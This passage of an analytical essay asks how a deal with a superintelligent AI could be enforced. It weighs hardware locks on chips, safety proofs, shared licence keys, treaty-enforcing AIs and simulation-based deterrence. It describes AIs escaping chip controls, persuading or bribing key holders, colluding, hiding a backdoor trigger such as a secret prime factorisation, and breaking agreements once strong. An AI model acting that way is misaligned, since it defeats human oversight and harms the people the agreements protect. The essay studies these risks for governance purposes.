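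Petrie suggests licences that last several days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop chips in legitimate use. In the earlier example of fast growth, a three-month licence would let the AI's chance of winning rise by another 15 percentage points after people decided to stop it, compared with about one point for a one-week licence.

Chips could also be designed to stop working outside approved locations. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Real networks are slower than light, and such a check usually shows only which country or region a chip is in. The timing also doesn't show which chip answered. That depends on the chip keeping its identity key secret, so even this check relies partly on good engineering.

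Another proposal would let a chip exchange data quickly only with an approved group of chips, so that nobody could combine many small groups into a large one. This restriction is becoming less useful because developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on computers spread across continents.

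### What exists so far

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some of the ratings are:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Available now | Physical inspections, export controls, monitoring of power use |
| Near term | Location checks in software, registers of who owns which chips |
| Needs research and development | Off-switches, meters that count a chip's computation, FlexHEG |
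| Speculative | Limits on connections built into chips, joint control of training runs by several parties |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Some of the groundwork exists. Nvidia's H100 chip has secret keys built in at the factory and can prove that it is running approved firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Nvidia also offers customers optional location reports. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that these reports only show whether a chip has left its permitted area, so a regulator or exporter still has to act. It proposes a chip that would both check its location and enforce the limit.

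Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure computation meters, and that the meters would take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI might speed up this work, but it might also speed up the development of superintelligence.

Existing chips are a further problem. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says owners can't add licences or location checks to chips that lack suitable firmware. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), some older chips could gain part of FlexHEG's abilities, but many will probably run for years with few guarantees or none.

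American law may soon require some form of location check. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this publicly.

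In mid-November 2026, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in its annual defence bill, with the final text due in December. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips include a way to detect diversion. The department could accept periodic inspections instead of location signals. Rehman objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear sites.

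Even if it passes, the act would do little to restrain a superintelligence. It would help officials find smuggled chips, but an AI in an American data centre would run on chips that were never exported.

### Could people run only software with a proof of safety?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful chips run a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe. These chips would do much more than count computation or check a licence.

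People would first write an exact specification, for example that nobody can get into a certain computer without valid credentials. An AI would then write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A simple checker, not written by the AI, would verify the proof before the program could run.

The plan relies on the fact that proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. One checker for Metamath, a large collection of computer-checked mathematics, has only 300 lines of code. People could therefore rely on a proof from an AI they didn't trust, even if the proof was far too long for anyone to read.

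In 2023, AI couldn't yet find the difficult proofs this plan requires, but Tegmark and Omohundro correctly expected that to change soon. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions that the company's Claude Fable 5 model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Finding proofs may no longer be the main obstacle.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof of safety would be enough. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. So if there is no proof that a computer is safe, some possible sequence of events makes it unsafe, and a hostile AI might find that sequence. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a proof is short enough for anyone to discover, or that the AI would find any dangerous sequence, so a system without a known proof could still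 be safe in practice.

The main objection is that a proof about a chip is about a mathematical description of the chip. A real chip heats up, ages and has manufacturing faults, and the proof covers these only if the description does. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that such descriptions are approximations and list finding limits on the error as a problem for future research. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when our understanding of physics next changes. A superintelligence makes this more worrying because it might discover the new physics first.

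The specification can also leave out something important. A proof that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials would still be correct if the AI persuaded an employee to hand over hers. Nobody knows how to write an exact specification for broad aims such as not harming humanity or dividing all resources equally. Proofs are therefore most useful for narrow rules, such as that a chip must stop when its licence runs out.

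### Unbroken or unbreakable?

Some locks have a mathematical guarantee that intelligence can't overcome. One of Petrie's back-up designs uses no cryptography. The chip and the licensing authority share a long list of random ones and zeros, and a valid licence must contain 50 of them from positions that the chip selects at random. An AI that knew nothing about those 50 digits, however intelligent, would have one chance in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, of guessing them all. This calculation assumes that both copies of the list have stayed secret.

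Petrie's main design relies on digital signatures, which offer a weaker kind of assurance. Experts trust a signature scheme because many people have tried to break it and nobody has found a practical way. Those failed attempts are evidence about the people who made them, and a superintelligence would be a new kind of attacker.

HAWK shows how quickly such evidence can change. It was a candidate for an American standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers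 confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day.

The attack put nobody's data at risk, because HAWK had not been deployed, and its larger versions remain impractical to break. The review process exists to find such flaws, and it had already exposed worse ones, including one that let another candidate, SIKE, be broken in an hour on a laptop. Anthropic also reported an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but the full cipher is still secure. The HAWK attack shows that two years without a successful attack can be poor evidence about what a stronger attacker will find, but it doesn't show that AI can break every scheme.

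Petrie proposes putting several kinds of security circuit in every chip, so that one discovery would not unlock them all. This would help a great deal if the circuits' weaknesses were unrelated. But chips are harder to repair than most software. A website can adopt a new signature scheme with an update, whereas changing a scheme built into a chip's circuits requires replacing the chip.

### Who would hold the keys?

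An unbreakable lock doesn't help if someone gives the AI the key. Tegmark and Omohundro think AIs will probably be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and warn that a small group with too much power becomes a target. Petrie and colleagues suggest that licences could require signatures from several governments.

The number of signatures involves a trade-off. Imagine that five governments hold keys. If the AI breaks the agreement, each has a 10% chance of wrongly signing its next licence. If the AI keeps the agreement, each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to sign. When the governments decide independently, the chances of a bad outcome are:

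| Signatures needed | A violator gets its licence | An innocent AI loses its licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three signatures protects fairly well against both mistakes. But an AI that found an argument to win over one government might use it on the other four. If all five always made the same mistakes, a violator would get its licence 10% of the time under any of these rules.

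Unlike most kinds of enforcement, expiring licences keep delay from helping the violator, because the chips stop if governments argue for too long. This advantage could easily disappear in practice. The authorities would have to renew licences for millions of chips every few days, and they would almost certainly automate the renewals. Stopping the AI would then take a deliberate decision again, which governments that depended on the AI might put off.

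People could try to remove the key holders and fix the rules permanently. David Dalrymple's original idea for FlexHEG was close to this. Chips would enforce agreed rules without reporting to anyone, and those rules would also limit how governments could change them later. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Nobody can yet define safety precisely enough for a chip to check it, and a mistake in the permanent part would be hard to correct.

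An off-switch also lets the key holders demand better terms from an obedient AI. FlexHEG could limit this danger by always allowing some basic computations, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. The AI might want its own key, so that people couldn't change the rules without its consent.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a risk of giving governments such a veto. If one government secretly found a way around the rules and then blocked every repair, the rules would bind every government except that one. An AI could do the same, and a superintelligent AI would be the most likely to find a way around the rules.

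### Chips outside the system

None of these mechanisms can restrain an AI that runs on other chips. At present, only Taiwan's TSMC, Samsung and Intel can make the most advanced chips, and TSMC dominates the business. With so few manufacturers, it is realistic to monitor the factories and keep a register of what they produce.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest testing a random sample of finished chips for signs of tampering. This would be much better at detecting large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. If inspectors tested one in every 1,000 chips, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips, but only a 1% chance if ten had been altered.

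The number of chips needed to cheat may fall quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If a dangerous AI needed 100,000 chips today and efficiency tripled every year, it would need only about 400 in five years. Old or unregistered chips could easily supply that many. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the option to restrain AI if its hardware becomes too difficult to track. It recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who could instead rent computing power from large data centres.

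The locks would fail completely if the AI could make its own chips. Aarne and Petrie note that a country with chip factories could similarly leave an agreement between governments gradually, by producing chips without the guarantees, though this would give other countries a chance to react. A chip factory is large, expensive and slow to build, so people might well notice an AI building one, but that would help only if they could still stop it.

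### What hardware can add to an enforcer

Hardware is therefore better understood as a way to prolong another enforcer's advantage than as an enforcer itself. Its designers mostly treat it this way. Aarne and Petrie focus on detecting attacks on the system and assume that governments will deter them by retaliating. Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections, but such evidence protects people only if someone is strong enough to act on it.

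The extra time could still be very valuable. In the running example, an equal split enforces itself until the AI's chance of winning reaches 62.5%. If that chance starts at 50% and rises by five percentage points a month, the agreement is safe for two and a half months. If limits on chips slowed the rise to one point a month, it would be safe for a year and two weeks. A limit that stopped the rise would keep the agreement safe for as long as states could protect the chips, keys and factories.

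Automatic limits on chips can also hinder the people they protect. Aarne and Petrie point out that if one party escapes automatic rules that bind everyone, the others may need time to free their own chips. If a superintelligent AI escaped, the AIs that people wanted to use against it might still be restricted. People would need a quick way to release those AIs, and the escaped AI would have a strong reason to try to use that method first.

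## Could an enforcer above both be built, or already exist?

Hardware can prolong an enforcer's advantage over a superintelligent AI, but the enforcer must have that advantage to begin with. People could try to build such an enforcer by making a new AI stronger than both sides and having it hold them to their agreement. One might also exist already. Some philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether alien civilisations, or beings running our world as a simulation, might give a superintelligence a reason to behave.

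### Proposals for an AI above everyone

Around 2001, Yudkowsky described a superintelligence he called the Sysop, after the system operator who looks after a computer network. It would act as an operating system for all the matter within human reach. People could do what they liked with their own share, but the Sysop would not carry out an action that violated someone else's rights, much as an operating system blocks one user from deleting another's files. Because this would make violations impossible, the Sysop would not need to punish them.

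In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more modest enforcer, an "AI Nanny" only somewhat more intelligent than people. It would have a worldwide surveillance system and a large force of robots, and would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. Goertzel wanted it to have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly making itself smarter, and a mandate to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The Nanny might outrank every government, but it would probably lose to a superintelligence that already existed. It could postpone the need for an agreement with a superintelligence, which may be very valuable, but it couldn't enforce that agreement afterwards.

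Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution run by AI could pursue its founding goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the power to defend itself. They assume that AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will set one up or that it would be good.

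Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors want different things. An AI need not die, and digital error correction can preserve a written charter, or an entire artificial mind, without losing any information. Keeping an AI's goals stable is harder, because it has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the original AI judges and starting fresh copies for each difficult case, so that no judge has had years to drift. The institution could brief each copy differently and take a majority vote.

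A vote among the judges would help only if they didn't all make the same mistakes, as with the governments that might hold the keys to chip licences. When a question kept dividing the judges, the institution could stop considering it and choose a safe option. A very cautious institution might even halt progress in philosophy and technology to keep unfamiliar questions from arising, which would be a large sacrifice for stability.

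Finnveden and colleagues also think these systems could solve commitment problems. Groups with different values could agree on a compromise, design AI systems with the goal of upholding it, and give those systems the military power to enforce it.

### How rivals could build a treaty AI

A treaty AI is an AI that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. They would first agree on its charter. Both parties would then watch every stage of training, so that neither could slip in data or code that favoured its own side, and each would examine the finished system with its own tools. They would share custody, perhaps by splitting the keys so that neither could retrain the system alone. Finally, they would give it enough control over their weapons to defeat whichever party broke the agreement.

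Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, considers an enforcer that doesn't need weapons. Several AI systems that can't read one another's intentions build an arbitrator that can, and it tells each of them whether the others mean to keep their promises. If the builders are about equally capable, they can be fairly confident that none of them has secretly biased it. But the arbitrator would have to be far more capable than the systems it examined. Leskelä points out that people, with brains of billions of neurons, still can't explain most of what goes on in a worm with 302.

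Governments might want an armed AI to enforce treaties in their own disputes. Armies are expensive, and most countries would be better off if all of them disarmed, but a country that disarms alone is vulnerable to its neighbours. The American states dealt with a similar problem by giving a federal government power over all of them. Rival great powers have never trusted a world authority enough to do the same. They might trust an AI more if it could show that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely. They could begin with small agreements and extend them as they gained confidence. Their leaders would also have less reason to refuse once AI systems already ran much of their armed forces.

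Two powers can reach a deal even if they want incompatible things. Suppose each wants to rule the whole world, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and war would destroy a fifth of everything. War is then worth 48% of the world to the stronger power and 32% to the weaker one. If they instead let the treaty AI draw lots with the same odds and enforce the result, the lottery is worth 60% to the stronger power and 40% to the weaker one. This fails if a power wants its rival to suffer, because it would then value the damage from war.

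Timing may be a bigger difficulty. Rising stakes make an agreement more valuable, but they also give a frightened government more reason to attack before anyone has finished building and checking the treaty AI. A permanent deal would also preserve the distribution of power that existed when it was signed. If the AIs that negotiated it were loyal to the leaders of the great powers and not to their citizens, those leaders could divide the world among themselves.

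For a treaty between people and an AI, everything depends on what people could do without one. In the example from the first section, the two sides were dividing a yearly income, and a rapid power shift was about to favour the AI. Over five years, measured in years' worth of income, they could expect:

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| People wait, and the AI demands new terms once it is strong | 1.96 | 3.04 |
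| A treaty AI enforces an equal split | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both sides prefer the treaty AI to war. But the AI does best if people wait, so it will accept a treaty AI only if it expects them to fight or halt its development otherwise. People would have to make the offer while they could still do either.

The enforcer also can't use up too many resources. War in this example destroys a fifth of the stakes, so an enforcer that permanently used up more than that would leave the two sides worse off on average than fighting now. Leskelä expects an arbitrator to need substantial resources, because it must stay well ahead of its subjects and so has to grow whenever they do. It might need those resources only temporarily if the parties made most of their valuable commitments early and rarely needed the arbitrator afterwards. But an AI that would break a treaty as soon as it could get away with it needs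 watching for as long as the treaty lasts.

People could avoid this race by having the enforcer limit the AI's growth. Finnveden and colleagues note that their institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by banning anything better. A treaty AI that could enforce such a ban would start out stronger than the other AI and stay stronger. The other AI would have to agree to remain weaker permanently, which it might do if its half of the resources were secure.

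### Could people check the design?

Two superintelligent AIs could inspect a treaty AI as equals, but people making a treaty with a superintelligent AI would be inspecting something that only the other party understood. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people aren't skilled enough to propose a trustworthy design, or to tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. A treaty AI secretly loyal to the other AI would be worse than none, because people would have handed it their weapons. Even AIs might miss a hidden flaw, as Assadi warned.

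People could ask AIs they already trust to help build an enforcer. When an institution builds a stronger AI, Finnveden and colleagues suggest making it only slightly stronger than the systems that test it, and having several testers with more processing power check each of its decisions. By repeating this, people might work up from AI systems they understand to one that could outrank a superintelligence. But a disloyal system that passed at any stage could approve disloyal successors. If each of twenty stages had a 1% chance of letting one through, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

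A treacherous AI could also wait for a sign that no tester can fake. For example, it could behave perfectly until it saw the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the result can be practically impossible. If nobody can find the factors today, testers cannot include them in a test, but the AI could recognise them at once by multiplying them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever it receives an input of this kind. The supervisors would have to be loyal and strong enough to stop it.

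These difficulties are much greater for people than for the other AI, which could probably find most of the back doors that people might try to hide. Joint construction might therefore give two equal powers good reason to trust the result, but it gives the weaker of two unequal partners much less. People would do better to build the enforcer themselves and let the AI inspect it. They might then have some reason to trust the design, provided they could make the enforcer strong enough before the AI overtook them.

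### Why not make the other AI trustworthy?

If people could build a superintelligent enforcer and be sure of its loyalty, they could presumably use the same methods on the AI they were bargaining with and would no longer need a treaty. If they couldn't make that AI trustworthy, they would have little reason to trust the enforcer.

One reply is that the enforcer needs a much simpler goal. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of an AI that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction. It must stop all flagrant uses and rarely interfere with normal life, but it can judge some borderline cases differently from its makers. They think this simpler version of the alignment problem is probably solvable, given enough time and investment. Similarly, an AI that enforced an equal split could misjudge hundreds of small disputes and still stop one side from taking 90%.

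People may also have had no say in how the other AI turned out. If a company trained it carelessly and it now resists changes to its goals, people can't retrain it properly, but they may still be able to train a second AI with more care. They would have to be quick, since Finnveden and colleagues warn that there may be no time to solve alignment once misaligned AI is in wide use.

I don't think a narrow charter removes the difficulty, though it does reduce it.

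The enforcer would still need broad abilities, because it would have to find hidden factories, see through the other AI's plans and win a war if necessary. A powerful AI with a simple goal may also pursue it in terrible ways, such as keeping two shares exactly equal by destroying whatever either side produced. The charter would have to rule out such methods, and each added rule would make it less narrow.

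An enforcer strong enough to outrank everybody might also take everything for itself. The earlier example assumed that a faulty enforcer would do nothing, so adding a separate enforcer with a 20% chance of failing cut the risk of an unpunished breach from 10% to 2%. If a faulty enforcer instead has a 50% chance of taking everything, the total risk is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 11%, slightly worse than the 10% people would face with no enforcer. With these numbers, people benefit only if that 50% chance is reduced to less than about 44%.

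### Who would restrain the enforcer?

Hobbes wanted a ruler strong enough to make everyone keep their agreements. John Locke answered this kind of argument in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He thought it would be foolish to escape from polecats and foxes by putting oneself in the power of a lion. He held that rulers have their power on trust and must obey the law, and that subjects may resist a ruler who breaks that trust. But resistance does little good against a ruler who can easily defeat all his subjects.

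Weingast described the same dilemma in a 1995 article: a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to seize it. His solution, like his model of the two groups of citizens, relies on people who can defeat the government if they act together.

In his 2007 Nobel lecture, the economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed the old Roman question of who will guard the guardians. If every guardian needs another guardian to watch it, the chain never ends. One solution he considered was to end the chain with someone who behaves ethically without being watched.

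A chain of enforcers can also form a circle. A president, a legislature and a court can each restrain the other two, with nobody above all three. Genoa's clans and its deliberately weak podestà restrained one another in a similar way. A circle can end the regress because each member behaves well for fear of the others, so none needs an outside guardian. But this works only if no member can defeat all the others combined.

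An enforcer that outranks both people and the AI can still meet this condition, because it only needs to be able to defeat each side alone. Suppose the AI has a strength of 100, people have 40, and the stronger side always wins. An enforcer with any strength between 100 and 140 could defeat either of them but would lose to both together.

The width of this range equals the strength of the weaker side. If the AI's strength grew to 2,000 and people's only to 45, the enforcer's would have to stay between 2,000 and 2,045, a margin of about 2%. Nobody is likely to measure the strength of superintelligent AIs that accurately. Once people had no strength left, the range would disappear, and any enforcer that could defeat the AI could defeat everyone. The circle also doesn't stop the enforcer and the AI from joining forces against people. Several treaty AIs might watch one another, but they could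 also collude, as any group of AIs could.

People could instead limit what the enforcer can do with its weapons. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One of their more speculative options, taken from Drexler, is the "active shield", a weapon with built-in constraints that let it fire only in response to an attack. A treaty AI with only such weapons could punish an attack but not start a war.

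Patell and Guest set demanding conditions for this to work. Outsiders must be able to confirm that the weapons have these constraints and that nobody is building replacements without them. The owner must not also have many ordinary weapons. It must be hard to trick the shields into detecting an attack that never happened, and a superintelligent enforcer might be better at such tricks than anyone.

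They also discuss escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the strong side loses if it breaks its promise. For example, a country could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them after a breach. The same might be possible with the chips running a treaty AI. The strong side could try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the weaker side at the same time.

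A treaty AI's behaviour before it gained power would be limited evidence of what it would do afterwards. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem with countries, whose intentions may change when they become dominant, partly because their leaders have never been in that position.

Once an enforcer is stronger than everyone else combined, no one else can control it, so its behavior depends on its own motives. This is also true of the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe. Its resets, votes and supervisors would guard against drift, but the supervisors would all serve the same charter, so they would also preserve any mistake in it. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to change only through a few approved means, such as democratic votes. People could then correct a mistake, provided the enforcer still obeyed the voters.

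### Aliens and the cosmic host

Finnveden and colleagues claim that nobody could overthrow such an institution, with the main exception of alien civilisations, which might already be stronger than it at first contact. But according to the best models they know of, the first sight of another civilisation is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions that favour aliens. An AI could break its agreement with people long before then.

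Only an extremely patient AI would worry about a punishment that distant. If it cared one millionth less about each year than about the year before, a loss a billion years from now would matter less than 1/10⁴³⁰ as much to it as the same loss today. The aliens would also have to find out what the AI had promised and care that it had broken its promise.

Another possibility is that distant powers could influence an AI without ever meeting it. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have preferences and agreements that prevail at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. His argument goes roughly as follows:

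1. A cosmic host probably exists. The universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or we may be living in a simulation.
2. Its members may share some norms. Those that never meet could still cooperate by predicting one another's choices.
3. The host may care about what happens in places it doesn't control, and it may be able to influence them indirectly.
4. A superintelligence would be better than people at working out what the norms are and why it should follow them.
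5. People therefore have moral and practical reasons to build a superintelligence that will respect those norms.

The indirect influence in the third step works through prediction. An AI on Earth might want a civilisation in an unreachable galaxy to build more paperclips. That civilisation might build them only if it predicts that AIs like this one keep their agreements. If the AI expects this, it has a reason to keep its own agreement, even though the two never exchange messages.

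Bostrom also thinks members of the host might support a common norm while disagreeing about other things, much as two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. Keeping agreements is one plausible such norm, since beings with very different goals can benefit from it.

The main objection is that nobody knows whether these norms exist or what they require, and they might not protect people at all. Bostrom mentions that a host could give more weight to powerful civilisations, or to older ones. It may want people to build a superintelligence because a superintelligence would be a more useful partner than they are. He also considers a case in which failed alignment usually produces AIs with the same goal. If most of the host consisted of such AIs, it might prefer people to fail at alignment too. An AI that cared about the host's opinion would then have little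 reason to give people half of everything.

The host might also be unable to reach our region, or choose not to interfere. Bostrom compares such a choice to that of a god who leaves room for free will, or a simulator who would make its experiment useless by intervening. No outside power visibly stepped in when the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees. Perhaps the host is interested only in superintelligences, but then it may not care much about their promises to people.

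### Promising to simulate the AI

Some people have tried to give an AI a more specific reason to fear simulators, building on a thought experiment that the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2004. Dr Evil, safe in a fortress on the Moon, plans to destroy the Earth. He learns that philosophers on Earth have made an exact copy of him in an exact copy of his fortress, and will torture the copy unless it surrenders. Dr Evil can't tell whether he is the original. Elga concludes that he should surrender, but isn't entirely comfortable with that answer.

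In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed using a similar idea to deter a hostile AI. People would publicly promise that, if they ever had a friendly superintelligence, they would ask it to simulate the hostile AI that might have arisen instead. The simulated AI would have the same goals and observations as a real one. If it tried to destroy humanity, they would switch it off before it achieved its goal, and if it spared humanity, they would let it achieve that goal. A real hostile AI that read about this promise couldn't be sure it wasn't the simulated one, so it would have a reason to spare people.

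Nelson's example is an AI that only wants to finish a long calculation. It has a 99% chance of finishing if it takes over the real Earth, and a 90% chance if it leaves people alone. If it is simulated, a takeover gives it no chance of finishing. It should then attempt a takeover only if it is more than about 91% sure (0.90/0.99) that it is real.

Nelson discussed Elga's argument in his blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) and listed six ways this could fail. Among other things, the AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its way of reasoning might lead it to reject the idea, or its makers might have programmed it to believe that its world is real. It might care only about things outside any simulation, or have a rule against letting anyone manipulate it. He thought the chance of success was small but not negligible.

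Before reading any such promises, an AI could also rewrite itself to ignore them. This would help the AI if the simulators then gave up. If they punished it anyway, the rewrite would leave it worse off whenever it had more than about a 9% chance of being simulated.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes rewards instead of threats. Humanity's descendants would run many realistic simulations of societies that lose control of a young AI. If a simulated AI leaves people free on Earth and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, it gets ten real planets. If it doesn't, it gets at most a server to run on. The AI has to commit before it becomes intelligent enough to work out whether it is in a simulation.

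By sparing people, an AI that values every planet equally gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in one of these simulations. Sparing them is worthwhile if it thinks the chance of being in one is at least 1 in 11.

Soares objects that humanity may have almost no chance of building a friendly superintelligence, which would leave hardly anyone to run the simulations. He calculates that if success were as unlikely as 75 coin tosses in a row coming up heads, the few successful civilisations would struggle to buy even one star for the others. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are that bad, and adds that the relevant odds may be those humanity had two hundred years ago, when its future was less settled. Soares also suspects that the survivors would have better uses for their resources. Matolcsi replies that a small number of willing people could provide all the resources needed.

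An equal split would cost far more than a planet. Suppose humanity has a probability w of getting a friendly superintelligence and otherwise loses control to a hostile one, and that the AI knows these odds. To make the hostile AI give up an amount c, humanity's descendants must promise a total of at least

c × (1 − w)/w.

Running more simulations doesn't reduce this total. Each one makes a real AI more suspicious that it is simulated, but it also requires another reward. For an AI that values all resources equally, the smallest totals are:

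| Chance of a friendly superintelligence | Price of sparing one planet | Price of giving people half of everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | Half of everything |
| 10% | 9 planets | 4.5 times everything |
| 1% | 99 planets | 49.5 times everything |

A civilisation that owned many galaxies could easily give away 99 planets, but it could not give away more than it owned. At even odds, people would have to give away as much in the worlds where they succeeded as they received in the others. An AI whose main goal was to survive or to finish a limited task would take much less to win over, and Matolcsi thinks people might get a better deal from one. With an AI that always seeks more, they might be able to secure the survival of life on Earth, but probably not an equal share.

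The AI would also have to believe that humanity's descendants would keep their side of the bargain. They would owe the reward only in a world where people had already won, and nobody there could force them to give it.
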